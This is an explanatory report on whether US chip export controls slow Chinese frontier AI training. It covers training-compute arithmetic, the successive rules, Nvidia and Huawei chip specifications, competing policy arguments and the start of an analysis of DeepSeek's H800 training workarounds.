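# Do US chip export controls slow Chinese frontier training when developers combine domestic accelerators with restricted GPUs?

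## What frontier training needs and what the United States restricts

Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export to China the processors that companies use to train the largest artificial-intelligence models. These processors are accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI, and the best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have still kept releasing strong models. They have used GPUs that Nvidia designed to fit under the rules, restricted GPUs (those that need, or came to need, a US licence) accessed by other routes, and increasingly domestic accelerators, especially Huawei's Ascend series. A developer that has both restricted GPUs and domestic chips has a mixed fleet. People disagree about whether the controls still slow frontier training in China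 when developers have mixed fleets. Much of the disagreement is about what a training run uses and which of those things the US rules restrict, which are engineering questions.

People in this debate use "frontier model" to mean either a model among the most capable at the time of its release or one among the most compute-intensive. The most capable models are usually also the most compute-intensive, but a developer with better methods can reach a given capability with less computation. Chip controls affect capability only through their effect on computation.

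### How developers train a large model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which a computer combines with text to predict what comes next. The text consists of tokens, each a word or part of one. Training starts from random parameters. The computer runs a batch of text through the model (the forward pass), measures how wrong the predictions were, works backwards to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjusts every parameter slightly. It repeats this many thousands of times.

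Pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, trains the model on trillions of tokens in this way. Post-training follows and includes both fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers to a problem and the developer's software rewards the good ones. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating text, so its hardware demands are closer to those of inference (serving a finished model to users) than to those of pre-training.

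Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into a model. A simple approximation covers pre-training:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many, which adds four. The estimate leaves out smaller items, such as the extra work that very long texts require, but it is accurate enough for comparing runs.

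The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, in which most of the parameters sit in separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, which its developer trained on Nvidia's H800, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, so the arithmetic scales with the 37 billion.

How long the run takes then depends on the hardware:

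run time = compute ÷ (chips × peak rate × utilization)

The peak rate is the number of operations per second a chip could perform if it were never idle. Utilization, or model FLOPs utilization (MFU), is the share of that peak used for the model's own calculations. It is never close to 100 per cent. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for its largest Llama 3 model, trained on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100s.

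Training a model with 40 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the scale of DeepSeek-V3, requires 6 × 40 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10²⁴, FLOP. An H800 has a peak rate of 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format that developers commonly use. Four thousand H800s would finish the run in about 30 days at 35 per cent utilization, or 26 days at 40 per cent. Nvidia's H20 has a peak rate of 148 trillion operations per second in the same format, so 4,000 of them would take about 200 days at 35 per cent.

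### Why memory and links matter as well as arithmetic

No single accelerator can hold a frontier model during training. In a common training setup, each parameter takes about 16 bytes of memory, which store the working copy, its gradient, a higher-precision copy and two running averages that guide the updates. A model with 600 billion total parameters therefore needs 9.6 terabytes, the full memory of 120 chips with 80 gigabytes each, before the system stores any intermediate results. A mixture-of-experts design reduces the arithmetic but not this memory requirement, because idle experts must still be stored.

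Developers therefore split the job across thousands of chips in several ways at once. Each group of chips keeps a copy of the model and processes different text, and the groups add up their corrections at the end of every step. Within a group, some chips hold the model's early layers and pass their results to the chips that hold later ones. Chips in the same server may split a single large multiplication and exchange partial results several times per layer. A mixture-of-experts model adds more traffic because, in each layer with experts, every token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back.

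Inside an Nvidia server, the chips exchange data over NVLink, which on the H100 moves 900 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. The network between servers is many times slower. When data arrives late, the chips sit idle, which lowers utilization in the run-time formula. Engineers can recover some of the lost time by having a chip work on one calculation while it waits for the data for another. The H800 turned out to be a test of how much they can recover.

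Chips also differ in memory bandwidth, the speed at which they read their own memory. In pre-training, a chip reads a block of parameters once and applies it to thousands of tokens, so arithmetic tends to be the bottleneck. When a model writes an answer, it produces one token at a time and has to read its active parameters again for each, so memory bandwidth often limits its speed. A chip can therefore be poor for pre-training but quite good for serving, and the H20 is the clearest example.

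Number formats affect all of these quantities. BF16 stores each number in 16 bits and FP8 in eight, so an FP8 number takes half the memory and link traffic, and a chip with FP8 circuits handles twice as many operations per second. FP8 is also less precise. Rounding errors can build up and spoil a run, so developers who train in FP8 keep the sensitive steps in a higher-precision format. Nvidia's H100 generation, including the versions made for China, supports FP8, but Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C do not. Huawei plans to introduce the format with the 950 series, according to its published roadmap.

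### The rules from 2022 to 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that administers export licences, set out the first controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). They covered chips that could transfer at least 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips and whose speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, was at least 4,800. The agency gave the example of a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 600 trillion at eight. Nvidia's A100, its leading chip of 2020, is almost exactly at both thresholds.

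Applications to export chips over the thresholds to China faced a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited China's military modernization, including nuclear weapons development, and its use of AI for surveillance. The rule applied to the whole country, on the argument that civilian and military research in China are hard to tell apart. It therefore covered commercial AI developers, although slowing them was not a stated aim in itself. The same rule restricted equipment for manufacturing advanced chips, which limits what Chinese factories can make for Huawei and therefore the domestic accelerators available for a mixed fleet.

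A chip was restricted only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the restriction by lowering one. Its H800 has the same peak arithmetic rate and memory as the H100, but Nvidia cut the NVLink bandwidth from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. The chip's ordinary connection to the rest of the server adds another 128, for a total of 528, which is below the 600 limit. Nvidia could sell the H800 in China without a licence for about a year.

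The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), issued that October, closed this opening. According to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, officials believed that chips like the H800 could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new rule dropped link speed as a criterion and judged chips on arithmetic alone, through a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

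TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

The formula includes a factor of two because datasheets count a multiply-and-add as two operations. TPP is therefore usually the advertised rate times the number of bits. An H800's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, and it is the same in FP8, where the rate doubles and the bit length halves. The calculation uses the rate for ordinary "dense" arithmetic. Chipmakers often advertise a rate twice as high, which applies only if half of the numbers in a calculation are zeros.

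A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its TPP was 4,800 or more, or if its TPP was 1,600 or more and its performance density (TPP divided by the area of the logic chip in square millimetres) was 5.92 or higher. CSET described the density test as a proxy for how advanced a chip is. It thought officials probably wanted to stop Chinese buyers from assembling many smaller modern chips, without restricting old data-centre hardware and gaming cards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary described the test as a way to pre-empt future workarounds. A band of somewhat weaker chips required advance notification and a 25-day review.

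The published rule took effect on 17 November 2023, but Nvidia disclosed in October that the government had made the licence requirement effective immediately for several of its chips, including the H800. The rule also covered sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they took delivery. These companies could still rent computing power from foreign data centres, and the US government did not move to require licences for this until November 2026 (The National Law Review, 2026).

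Nvidia responded with the H20, whose specifications closely follow the rule's limits. It performs 148 trillion operations per second in BF16, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the notification band begins for chips of its performance density. That density is 2.9, based on a logic chip of about 814 square millimetres, and a density of 3.2 would have put the H20 in the band under another clause. Because the rule no longer counted link speed, Nvidia restored the full 900 gigabytes per second, and it fitted more and faster memory than the H100 has. The H20 therefore has faster links than the H800 but less than a sixth of its computing speed.

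In December 2024 the Bureau added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that every large accelerator needs, including those Huawei designs.

### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the order covered any chip that matched the H20 in memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two, so the controls again included properties that the 2023 rule had left out. Nvidia said in July that officials had promised to grant licences, and in August the Trump administration began issuing them under an arrangement that gave the government 15 per cent of the revenue. By then Chinese regulators had begun to question the chip's security and discourage companies from buying it. Nvidia reported only small H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October.

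On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, and of AMD's comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) dates the rule implementing the decision to 13 January 2026. The rule took effect two days later.

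Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials decide case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The MI325X, at roughly 20,900 and 6,000, fits just inside, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation lies well outside. This is a change in how officials treat applications. The licence requirement itself remains, and the conditions are considerable:

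- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the volume that the maker has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorized remote access.

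Covington pointed out that re-exports from third countries and transfers within China still face a presumption of denial. On a plain reading, the volume cap also excludes chips made only for China, such as the H800, because the cap is half of a chip's US sales and these chips have none.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, defended the change in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement (2026), arguing that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. But in February 2026, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, said that H200 shipments had stalled over the conditions attached to approvals. The report's headline claim rests on one unnamed official. In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate committee that no H200s had gone to China, according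 to *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei*, a New York Times story carried by The Business Times in May. The same story reported that Beijing was directing technology companies to buy domestic chips. Legal permission to sell a chip to China is therefore weak evidence of how many a Chinese developer has.

### The chips compared

The figures for the H100, H200 and B200 come from Nvidia's datasheets. Nvidia sold the H800 and H20 only in China, and their specifications come from product documents that resellers and the trade press reproduced. The 910C figures come from a 2025 paper by Huawei's engineers on the company's CloudMatrix 384 system, and the 950DT figures are targets Huawei announced in September 2025. The 910B figures are the least reliable because Huawei sold several versions and the published numbers come largely from analysts and vendors. Peak rates are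 for dense arithmetic, and link speeds are totals for both directions.

| Chip | Peak rate in BF16 (trillion operations/s) | TPP | Memory and its bandwidth | Link speed (GB/s) | Legal status for use in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 15,800 | 80 GB, 3.35 TB/s | 900 | Licence required since October 2022 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,800 | 80 GB, 3.35 TB/s | 400 | Free to sell until October 2023, licence required since |
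| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 96 GB, 4.0 TB/s | 900 | Licence required since April 2025; first licences August 2025 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 141 GB, 4.8 TB/s | 900 | Licence required; case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 2,250 | 36,000 | 180 GB, about 8 TB/s | 1,800 | Licence required; presumption of denial |
| Ascend 910B | about 320 | about 5,100 | 64 GB, about 1.6 TB/s | about 390 | Domestic product; see below |
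| Ascend 910C | 752 | 12,000 | 128 GB, 3.2 TB/s | 784 | Domestic product; see below |
| Ascend 950DT | not stated (1,000 in FP8) | 8,000 | 144 GB, 4.0 TB/s | 2,000 | Domestic product, planned for late 2026 |

In practice, Chinese developers' use of Ascend chips is limited by how many Huawei can get made and how well they work. US export law does not stop Huawei from selling them to Chinese customers the way it stops Nvidia. The Bureau warned in May 2025 that using the 910B or 910C could breach US rules because their makers had probably relied on US technology without a licence, but Chinese developers have kept using them.

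On paper, the 910C has about three quarters of the H100's BF16 throughput and more memory than the H100, which it achieves by joining two processors in one package. The gap in throughput is wider in FP8 because the H100 doubles its rate and the 910C cannot. The 950DT, which Huawei presents as a chip for training and for generating text, has a lower TPP than the 910C but improves on it in FP8 support, memory bandwidth and above all link speed. None of these figures accounts for utilization, and developers can learn very little from a chip's peak rate until someone has kept thousands of the chips busy for weeks.

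### What it means to slow training

The controls slow Chinese training if they make it happen later, on a smaller scale or at greater cost than it would have without them. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Chinese companies could buy any chip they could pay for, so every estimate of the effect has to use a substitute. Some estimates compare Chinese developers with American ones, which also differ in money and staff. Others use the trend before 2022, the Chinese developers' own accounts or a calculation from chip specifications.

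Export controls can affect any of the hardware terms in the run-time formula. The H800's weaker links threatened utilization, while the H20 had a lower peak rate. An outright ban reduces the number of chips unless the developer finds substitutes, which may also have lower peak rates and utilization. Developers are more likely to train a smaller model or use fewer tokens than to accept the longer run implied by the formula. They rarely let a run last most of a year, because its methods would be out of date by the end. A Chinese run that finished in two months is therefore weak evidence that hardware was no constraint.

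A chip shortage can also affect work outside the main training run. Developers test designs and data mixtures in many smaller runs before committing to a large one, and a company short of chips can cut these tests to protect its flagship model. That model then appears on time, but later models may improve more slowly. Serving users also competes with training for chips. Answering a query takes far less computation than training a model, but a popular product answers a great many queries, so a company might limit its users to keep research going. Evidence about how a shortage affects large runs, experiments or service to users does not settle how it affects the other two.

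Domestic accelerators add to the total in all three uses, even if they are worse than Nvidia's chips. If the developer with 4,000 H800s at 35 per cent utilization added 4,000 Ascend 910Cs at an illustrative 25 per cent, its usable computing power would rise by about 54 per cent. Adding 4,000 H100s at 35 per cent instead would raise it by 100 per cent. On these assumptions, the controls still leave the developer with almost a quarter less computing power than it would otherwise have had. The remaining shortfall depends on how many Ascends Huawei can deliver, what utilization they reach, and how many Nvidia chips the developer would have bought without the controls.

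## Three views of what the controls do to Chinese training

Few people in this debate deny that a ban leaves Chinese developers with fewer good chips in the short run. They disagree about how large the shortfall is, how long it will last and whether the rules, as enforced, cause much of one. Some think the controls slow training because nothing available in China can replace the missing GPUs. Others think the controls push developers towards Chinese chips and methods that need less computing power, so that any delay is short and the United States ends up worse off. A third group argues that Chinese developers have trained on restricted chips despite the controls, so good Chinese models are poor evidence about what controls can do. Several people hold more than one of these positions.

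### The case that controls slow training

Chris McGuire gives the most detailed version in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published in December 2025. He worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden.

He starts from the view that China matches or beats the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation, so the American lead rests on "access to advanced computing power". By his figures, the compute used in frontier training runs, meaning the most compute-intensive ones, has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If a developer only doubles its computing power in a year, its computing power relative to what a frontier run needs therefore falls by more than half.

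A chip shortage affects more than the flagship training run. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for research. Carnegie expects an advantage in chips to compound, since more chips make better products, which bring in revenue for more research. If that is right, withholding a GPU sets a Chinese developer back by more than that GPU's share of one training run.

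McGuire then argues that Huawei's chips are too weak to fill the gap. He puts the best American chips at about five times the power of Huawei's best, rising to seventeen times by the second half of 2027. These ratios use TPP, a measure based on each chip's best number format, and appear to rely on Nvidia's four-bit rates. Developers mostly pre-train at eight or 16 bits. In BF16, a 16-bit format, Nvidia's B200 has about three times the peak rate of the Ascend 910C, so the difference is smaller than McGuire's figure but still large. A speaker at a CFR briefing called the H200 six times better than the best chip available to China. That is true compared with the H20, but on paper the H200 is only about 1.3 times as fast as the 910C.

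McGuire also claims that Huawei makes too few chips. His median forecast is 400,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2025 and a million chips in 2026, half of them 910Cs and half from the 950 series. That gives Huawei under 3 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power. Even when he doubles the forecast, Huawei reaches only about 5 per cent in 2025 and then falls, because Nvidia's output grows faster.

Nvidia's worldwide output is a poor measure of the controls' effect because Chinese companies would never have bought all of it. Carnegie cites a more useful estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China would buy more than two million chips in a year without restrictions. If those were all H200s, they would total about 32 billion TPP. McGuire's median forecast for Huawei in 2026 is about 10 billion. Chinese developers would therefore have roughly 10 billion with the controls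 and 42 billion without them, assuming Huawei makes the same number of chips either way. This calculation leaves out smuggled chips, licensed sales, other Chinese chipmakers and utilization. It still suggests a shortfall of the kind McGuire describes, though a much smaller one than his comparison with Nvidia implies.

McGuire concludes from these premises that Huawei's difficulties are "evidence that the controls are working". He estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own industry could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. In a Reuters report that Telegraph India carried in February 2026, Saif Khan, another former National Security Council official, called H200 approvals a "lifeline" for Chinese companies.

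The argument is weaker on causes, because Chinese developers could be short of computing power for reasons other than the controls, such as having less money. McGuire reports that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. He attributes this mainly to the controls, since Chinese companies cannot get the chips. But lower revenue and more cautious investors would produce the same figures, and the head of one leading Chinese developer has apparently said that both factors matter.

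### What Liang Wenfeng apparently told investors

Liang Wenfeng, who founded and runs DeepSeek, seems to have spoken to investors for nearly four hours in May 2026, around the time of the company's first outside funding round. Few people are better placed to know what limits training in China, but the record of his remarks is poor.

*来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), published by the Chinese business site Huxiu, reproduced a PDF that had circulated in WeChat groups. According to Huxiu's editorial note, the date of 20 May comes from the file itself. Speech-recognition software had produced the text, and an AI system had tidied it without separating the speakers, so an investor's remark could be mistaken for Liang's. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the text. Huxiu had no recording to check it against and warned that names and numbers might be wrong. At least one name is clearly wrong, since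 Liang appears at one point to call a DeepSeek model "DDCP".

A second version of the talk, Wallstreetcn's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, carries 118 numbered remarks that Tencent Tech, the news outlet of the internet company Tencent, said it had taken from a record of the meeting. Both versions most likely come from one machine transcript, so the second probably doesn't independently confirm the first. They contain the same slips, including a sentence in which Liang describes *not* releasing models openly as a concession to others, when he is arguing the opposite. Tencent put 10 billion yuan into the funding round, so it was well placed to know whether the meeting took place. It seems reasonable to treat the talk as probably real, its general drift as fairly reliable and any single figure in it as doubtful.

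According to the transcript, Liang said the gap with the United States was in computing power, not talent. He thought Chinese and American developers recruit from much the same pool of people. He attributed even the difference in expertise to compute, because researchers in China have fewer chips, so they run fewer experiments and learn less. He also said DeepSeek chooses the size of a model based on what its chips can train, and would train larger models if it could. The company was buying every chip it could get at a reasonable price, and he thought his purchasing team would be doing very well if it managed to spend 20 billion (presumably yuan) in the year.

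This supports McGuire's premise about compute quite directly, including the part about experiments. It gives less support to the claim that the controls cause the shortage. Liang said compute is short because companies in China cannot buy the chips and because they invest less capital than American companies. Only the first reason could be an effect of the controls.

Elsewhere in the same transcript, he says that money and resources are not a problem and that nothing except losing his team could set DeepSeek back by more than six months or a year. This seems hard to reconcile with his calling resources the biggest bottleneck. He most likely thinks a chip shortage delays success without preventing it, which would still count as slowing. He also had a reason to stress computing power to investors, who can do more about a shortage of chips than about a shortage of talent.

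### The case that controls redirect training

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that strict controls push Chinese companies to build their own alternatives faster. Reuters reported in February 2026, in a story carried by Telegraph India, that Huang and David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, argued that shipping advanced chips to China discourages Huawei and others from redoubling their efforts to catch up.

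In one view, a company that cannot buy more chips has more to gain from getting more out of each one, and it keeps whatever methods it finds. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research in Beijing, told the New York Times, in a story carried by The Business Times, that the controls were not freezing Chinese AI. "They are forcing China to build an alternative stack," she said, meaning a set of chips, software and models that work together.

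The next premise is that Nvidia's lost customers go to Huawei. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, the controls protected Huawei from foreign competition and helped convince Chinese firms and officials that self-sufficiency "was no longer optional". Customers fund Huawei's research, find faults and write software. DeepSeek, for example, uses its technical papers to suggest changes that chipmakers could make so that its models run better. Customers' software work matters because most AI software is written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and every developer that moves its code to Huawei's Ascend chips makes the move easier for others.

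Huang said on a podcast in April 2026 that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek came out on Huawei first. Later that month, DeepSeek released a preview of V4, a model adapted for Huawei's chips, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. Huawei said its chips were used for some of the model's training.

The final premise is that the controls hurt American companies. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2025) argued that the US market alone is too small to pay for each new generation of chips, and pointed to the $5.5 billion hit that Nvidia reported after the government restricted the H20. Similarly, a Brookings essay argues that extending chip controls to more countries and shutting out Chinese models would mostly isolate American companies. Together, these premises imply that the controls are self-defeating,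 because the United States gives up sales and influence for a short delay.

Nvidia would earn billions from unrestricted sales to China, which is a reason to discount Huang's judgements of how strong his Chinese rivals are, though he could still be right. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire disputed Huang's claim that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. Sun and the think-tank writers do not sell chips, so their versions of the case are a better basis for judging it.

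Liang's remarks also support this view. According to Huxiu's summary of the talk, he expected domestic chips to lose their reputation for poor software and tools within a year, and he saw manufacturing capacity as the only real bottleneck. DeepSeek was adapting its work to Huawei's 950 series and developing tools around TileLang, a higher-level language for programming accelerators that makes it easier to move code from one chip to another.

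But if capacity is the bottleneck, Huawei can already sell everything it can get made, and Nvidia's return to the market would take few sales from it. The redirection argument depends on extra demand leading to more chips, and it is unclear how much it does. The chip controls send customers to Huawei, but the controls on manufacturing equipment limit what it can make for them. McGuire says SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, cannot get beyond the seven-nanometre generation, which Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020. More revenue might help SMIC find a way round this over several years, but it is unlikely to do much in one or two.

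It is also unclear how much of China's effort the chip controls caused. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an "all-out effort" in response to the technology controls as a whole. But Huawei already had an Ascend 910, made by TSMC of Taiwan, in 2019, three years before the October 2022 rules. Only growth that would not have happened without the controls counts against them.

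Selling American chips to Chinese developers may not keep them dependent on those chips either. A Just Security article calls this dependence an illusion, because Huawei and others are working on software that can run on both American and Chinese chips. It argues that the total computing power China can assemble is what matters. While the H200 was legally on offer, Beijing issued instructions to buy domestic chips, which also suggests that it wants to replace American chips whatever Washington does. McGuire, however, interprets China's earlier refusal of the H20 as a negotiating tactic to get better chips.

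Huawei's own plans give limited support to the view that the delay is short. By McGuire's reading of the company's roadmap, its first chip to beat the H200 will be the Ascend 960, due at the end of 2027, about three and a half years after the H200 reached customers. It is hard to describe that hardware delay as brief, but it doesn't measure how far training lags, because developers can make up for weaker chips with more of them, better links between them and better training methods.

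### The case that controls leak

CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* attributes DeepSeek's success partly to failures in how the United States implemented its earlier controls. The clearest case is the H800, which Nvidia sold legally in China until October 2023. People who emphasize leaks also point to smuggled and rented chips.

The evidence for some smuggling is now strong. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The admission is more credible because it is awkward for his company. He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. His statement does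 not indicate the scale of the smuggling or show that any particular model was trained on smuggled hardware.

Ten days earlier, the Commerce Department had added Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer, to its trade blacklist. According to the Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), US authorities had been investigating since 2024 whether the company diverted AI chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls, and a blacklisting is not a court finding that it broke the law. The allegation that DeepSeek trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips is more specific, but the unnamed official who made it would not say how the government got its information.

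Renting is different because it was mostly legal. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes a letter in which Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. The November 2026 rule addresses this with a threshold of 12 million TPP of computing capacity across a data centre or linked data centres. That equals about 760 H100s, far fewer than a frontier run uses. Any effect on training will appear only in models started after the rule. The strong Chinese models of 2025 and most of 2026 date from when this route was open.

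If a good Chinese model was trained on restricted chips, it does not support the popular conclusions that controls cannot work or that domestic chips are good enough, because the developer got round the controls and used other chips instead of domestic ones. Khan overstates the case by treating the alleged smuggling of Blackwells as proof of a "massive shortfall" in Chinese chips. A company might smuggle chips because it has no alternative, or because they are better and it can afford them, and the smuggling alone is not enough to tell which.

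Attributing strong Chinese models to leaks in the controls can also make the case for controls impossible to test, because weak models are already counted as evidence that the controls work. Testing it requires evidence about which chips a developer used and how many, which is hard to get.

Policymakers deciding whether to tighten enforcement need to know what well-enforced controls would do. Whether the controls have slowed training so far is a separate question, which depends on the controls as they were, including the smuggling and the rented data centres. CSIS thinks better enforcement can "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts. Leaky controls can still cause some delay. Smuggled chips probably cost more, arrive irregularly and come without the maker's support, and developers who rent chips have to keep their most valuable work in someone else's data centre.

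Chips licensed by the US government reflect a change of policy rather than a failure of enforcement. Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO* (2026) reports, citing figures from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, that the Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. If they were all H200s and all arrived, they would supply about 14 billion TPP, more than McGuire's median forecast for Huawei's whole output in 2026. However, approved chips may not be delivered, as the stalled H200 shipments show.

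### How far the views are compatible

Dan Kim, chief strategy officer at the research firm TechInsights and a Commerce Department official under Biden, holds two of these views. He told the New York Times that the controls had limited China's ability to make advanced chips in volume and had also pushed Chinese companies to innovate. Both can be true because the effects can arrive at different times.

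An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose Chinese developers would import 100 units of computing power a year without controls, and domestic chipmakers supply 30 units in the first year. Domestic supply doubles every year with controls, because the chipmakers are sure of their customers, but grows 50% a year without them, because the chipmakers have to compete with Nvidia.

| Year | New computing power with controls | New computing power without controls |
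|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 130 |
| 2 | 60 | 145 |
| 3 | 120 | 168 |
| 4 | 240 | 201 |
| 5 | 480 | 252 |

In this example, the controls slow training for three years. In the fourth year, Chinese developers get more new computing power than they would have without controls, and by the end of the fifth they have received more in total. Someone would therefore side with McGuire after looking only at the second year, but with Huang after looking only at the fifth.

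The result depends heavily on the growth rates. If factory capacity limits domestic growth to 50% a year in both cases, developers under the controls are 100 units worse off every year. The example also favours the redirection argument by keeping imports flat, even though Nvidia's chips keep improving and Chinese demand keeps rising.

Every smuggled or rented GPU reduces both the slowdown and the pressure to switch to Ascend, though it may not reduce them equally. A Chinese company that can still get some Nvidia chips, but doubts that it always will, has good reason to train on Nvidia now while paying Huawei to improve. That would be unfortunate for the United States, because the controls would cause a small delay while strongly encouraging substitution.

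People who agree on the timing could still disagree about the policy. A Brookings essay discusses an argument by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman that much depends on whether AI is about to accelerate towards superintelligence or plateau. If superintelligence is within reach and hard for others to imitate quickly, a few years of delay could matter a great deal, and the United States should tighten the controls. If AI plateaus for a long time, the later years in the table would matter more.

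The two main camps' views imply opposite trends in China's chip shortage. McGuire expects the shortage to get worse through 2027, because demand for compute is growing faster than Huawei's output. Those who think the delay is short are right only if the shortage is easing by then.

### The facts in dispute

Most of the disagreement comes down to six factual questions:

1. How much did the H800's slower links cost the developers who trained on it? A small cost would mean that clever engineering can offset at least some kinds of restriction. It would not show that engineering can make up for missing chips.
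2. Can Ascend chips carry the pre-training of a frontier model, and at what utilization? If they cannot, adding more of them helps mainly with other work.
3. How do developers combine Ascends with Nvidia GPUs? They might give each kind of chip a different job, such as pre-training or serving users, or spread a single training job over both. The more freely they can do either, the less each missing GPU matters.
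4. How many usable chips do Huawei, smuggling, overseas rental and licensed sales each supply? Both McGuire's shortfall and the importance of leaks depend on this.
5. What do developers' own disclosures reveal about the compute and the chips behind their models? Without this, nobody can tell a success for domestic hardware from a success for smugglers.
6. Has the gap in capability between American and Chinese models changed in a way that the controls explain better than money, methods or copying do?

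## What training on the H800 cost Chinese developers

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-documented case of a Chinese developer training a strong model on a chip that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy US rules. DeepSeek published the size of its cluster, the hours the run took and the methods that kept the chips busy. Judging by these figures, the H800's slower links probably accounted for less than 15 per cent of the training time, and having so few H800s probably slowed the company more.

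### What Nvidia removed

The H800 kept the H100's memory and its speed at AI arithmetic, but Nvidia cut the NVLink bandwidth between GPUs from 450 gigabytes per second in each direction to 200. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the company's own engineers, reports that DeepSeek could use about 160 of the 200 gigabytes per second in practice. Nvidia also reduced the chip's speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but very little for training language models. When the H800 came out in 2023, Tom's Hardware predicted in *Nvidia Gimps H100 Hopper GPU to Sell as H800 to China* that the slower links would cause "a significant performance hit" and lengthen training.

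Nvidia did not slow the network between H800 servers. *MoE Parallel Folding* (2025) describes Nvidia's Eos cluster, whose H100 servers connect to each other at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second. DeepSeek gave each of its eight-chip H800 servers eight network cards of that speed. The H800's reduced bandwidth therefore affected only traffic inside a server, where its links were still about four times as fast as the network between servers.

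Slow links hurt mixture-of-experts models most, because these models do little arithmetic on each token but move it between chips a lot. By Zhao and colleagues' count, training V3 takes 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token). In 58 of V3's 61 layers, each token goes to eight of 256 experts, which are spread across 64 chips in eight servers. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), these transfers took about as long as the arithmetic. Doing one after the other would have left the chips' arithmetic circuits idle about half the time.

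DeepSeek blamed this mainly on traffic between servers, which developers using H100s would have faced too. The H800's weaker NVLink made the problem harder to solve, because developers normally reduce that traffic by exchanging more of the data within each server.

### How DeepSeek worked around the slow links

DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. It avoided tensor parallelism, the common practice of splitting single multiplications between chips, because this is inefficient over the H800's slow NVLink. Instead, it gave different layers to different chips and spread the model's experts across many chips. Each chip then had to hold more, so the engineers saved memory in other ways, such as recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them.

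They also limited each token to experts on at most four of the eight servers. The token crosses the network once per server, and NVLink then passes copies to the chips that hold its experts. This halves the worst-case network traffic per token, from eight transfers to four.

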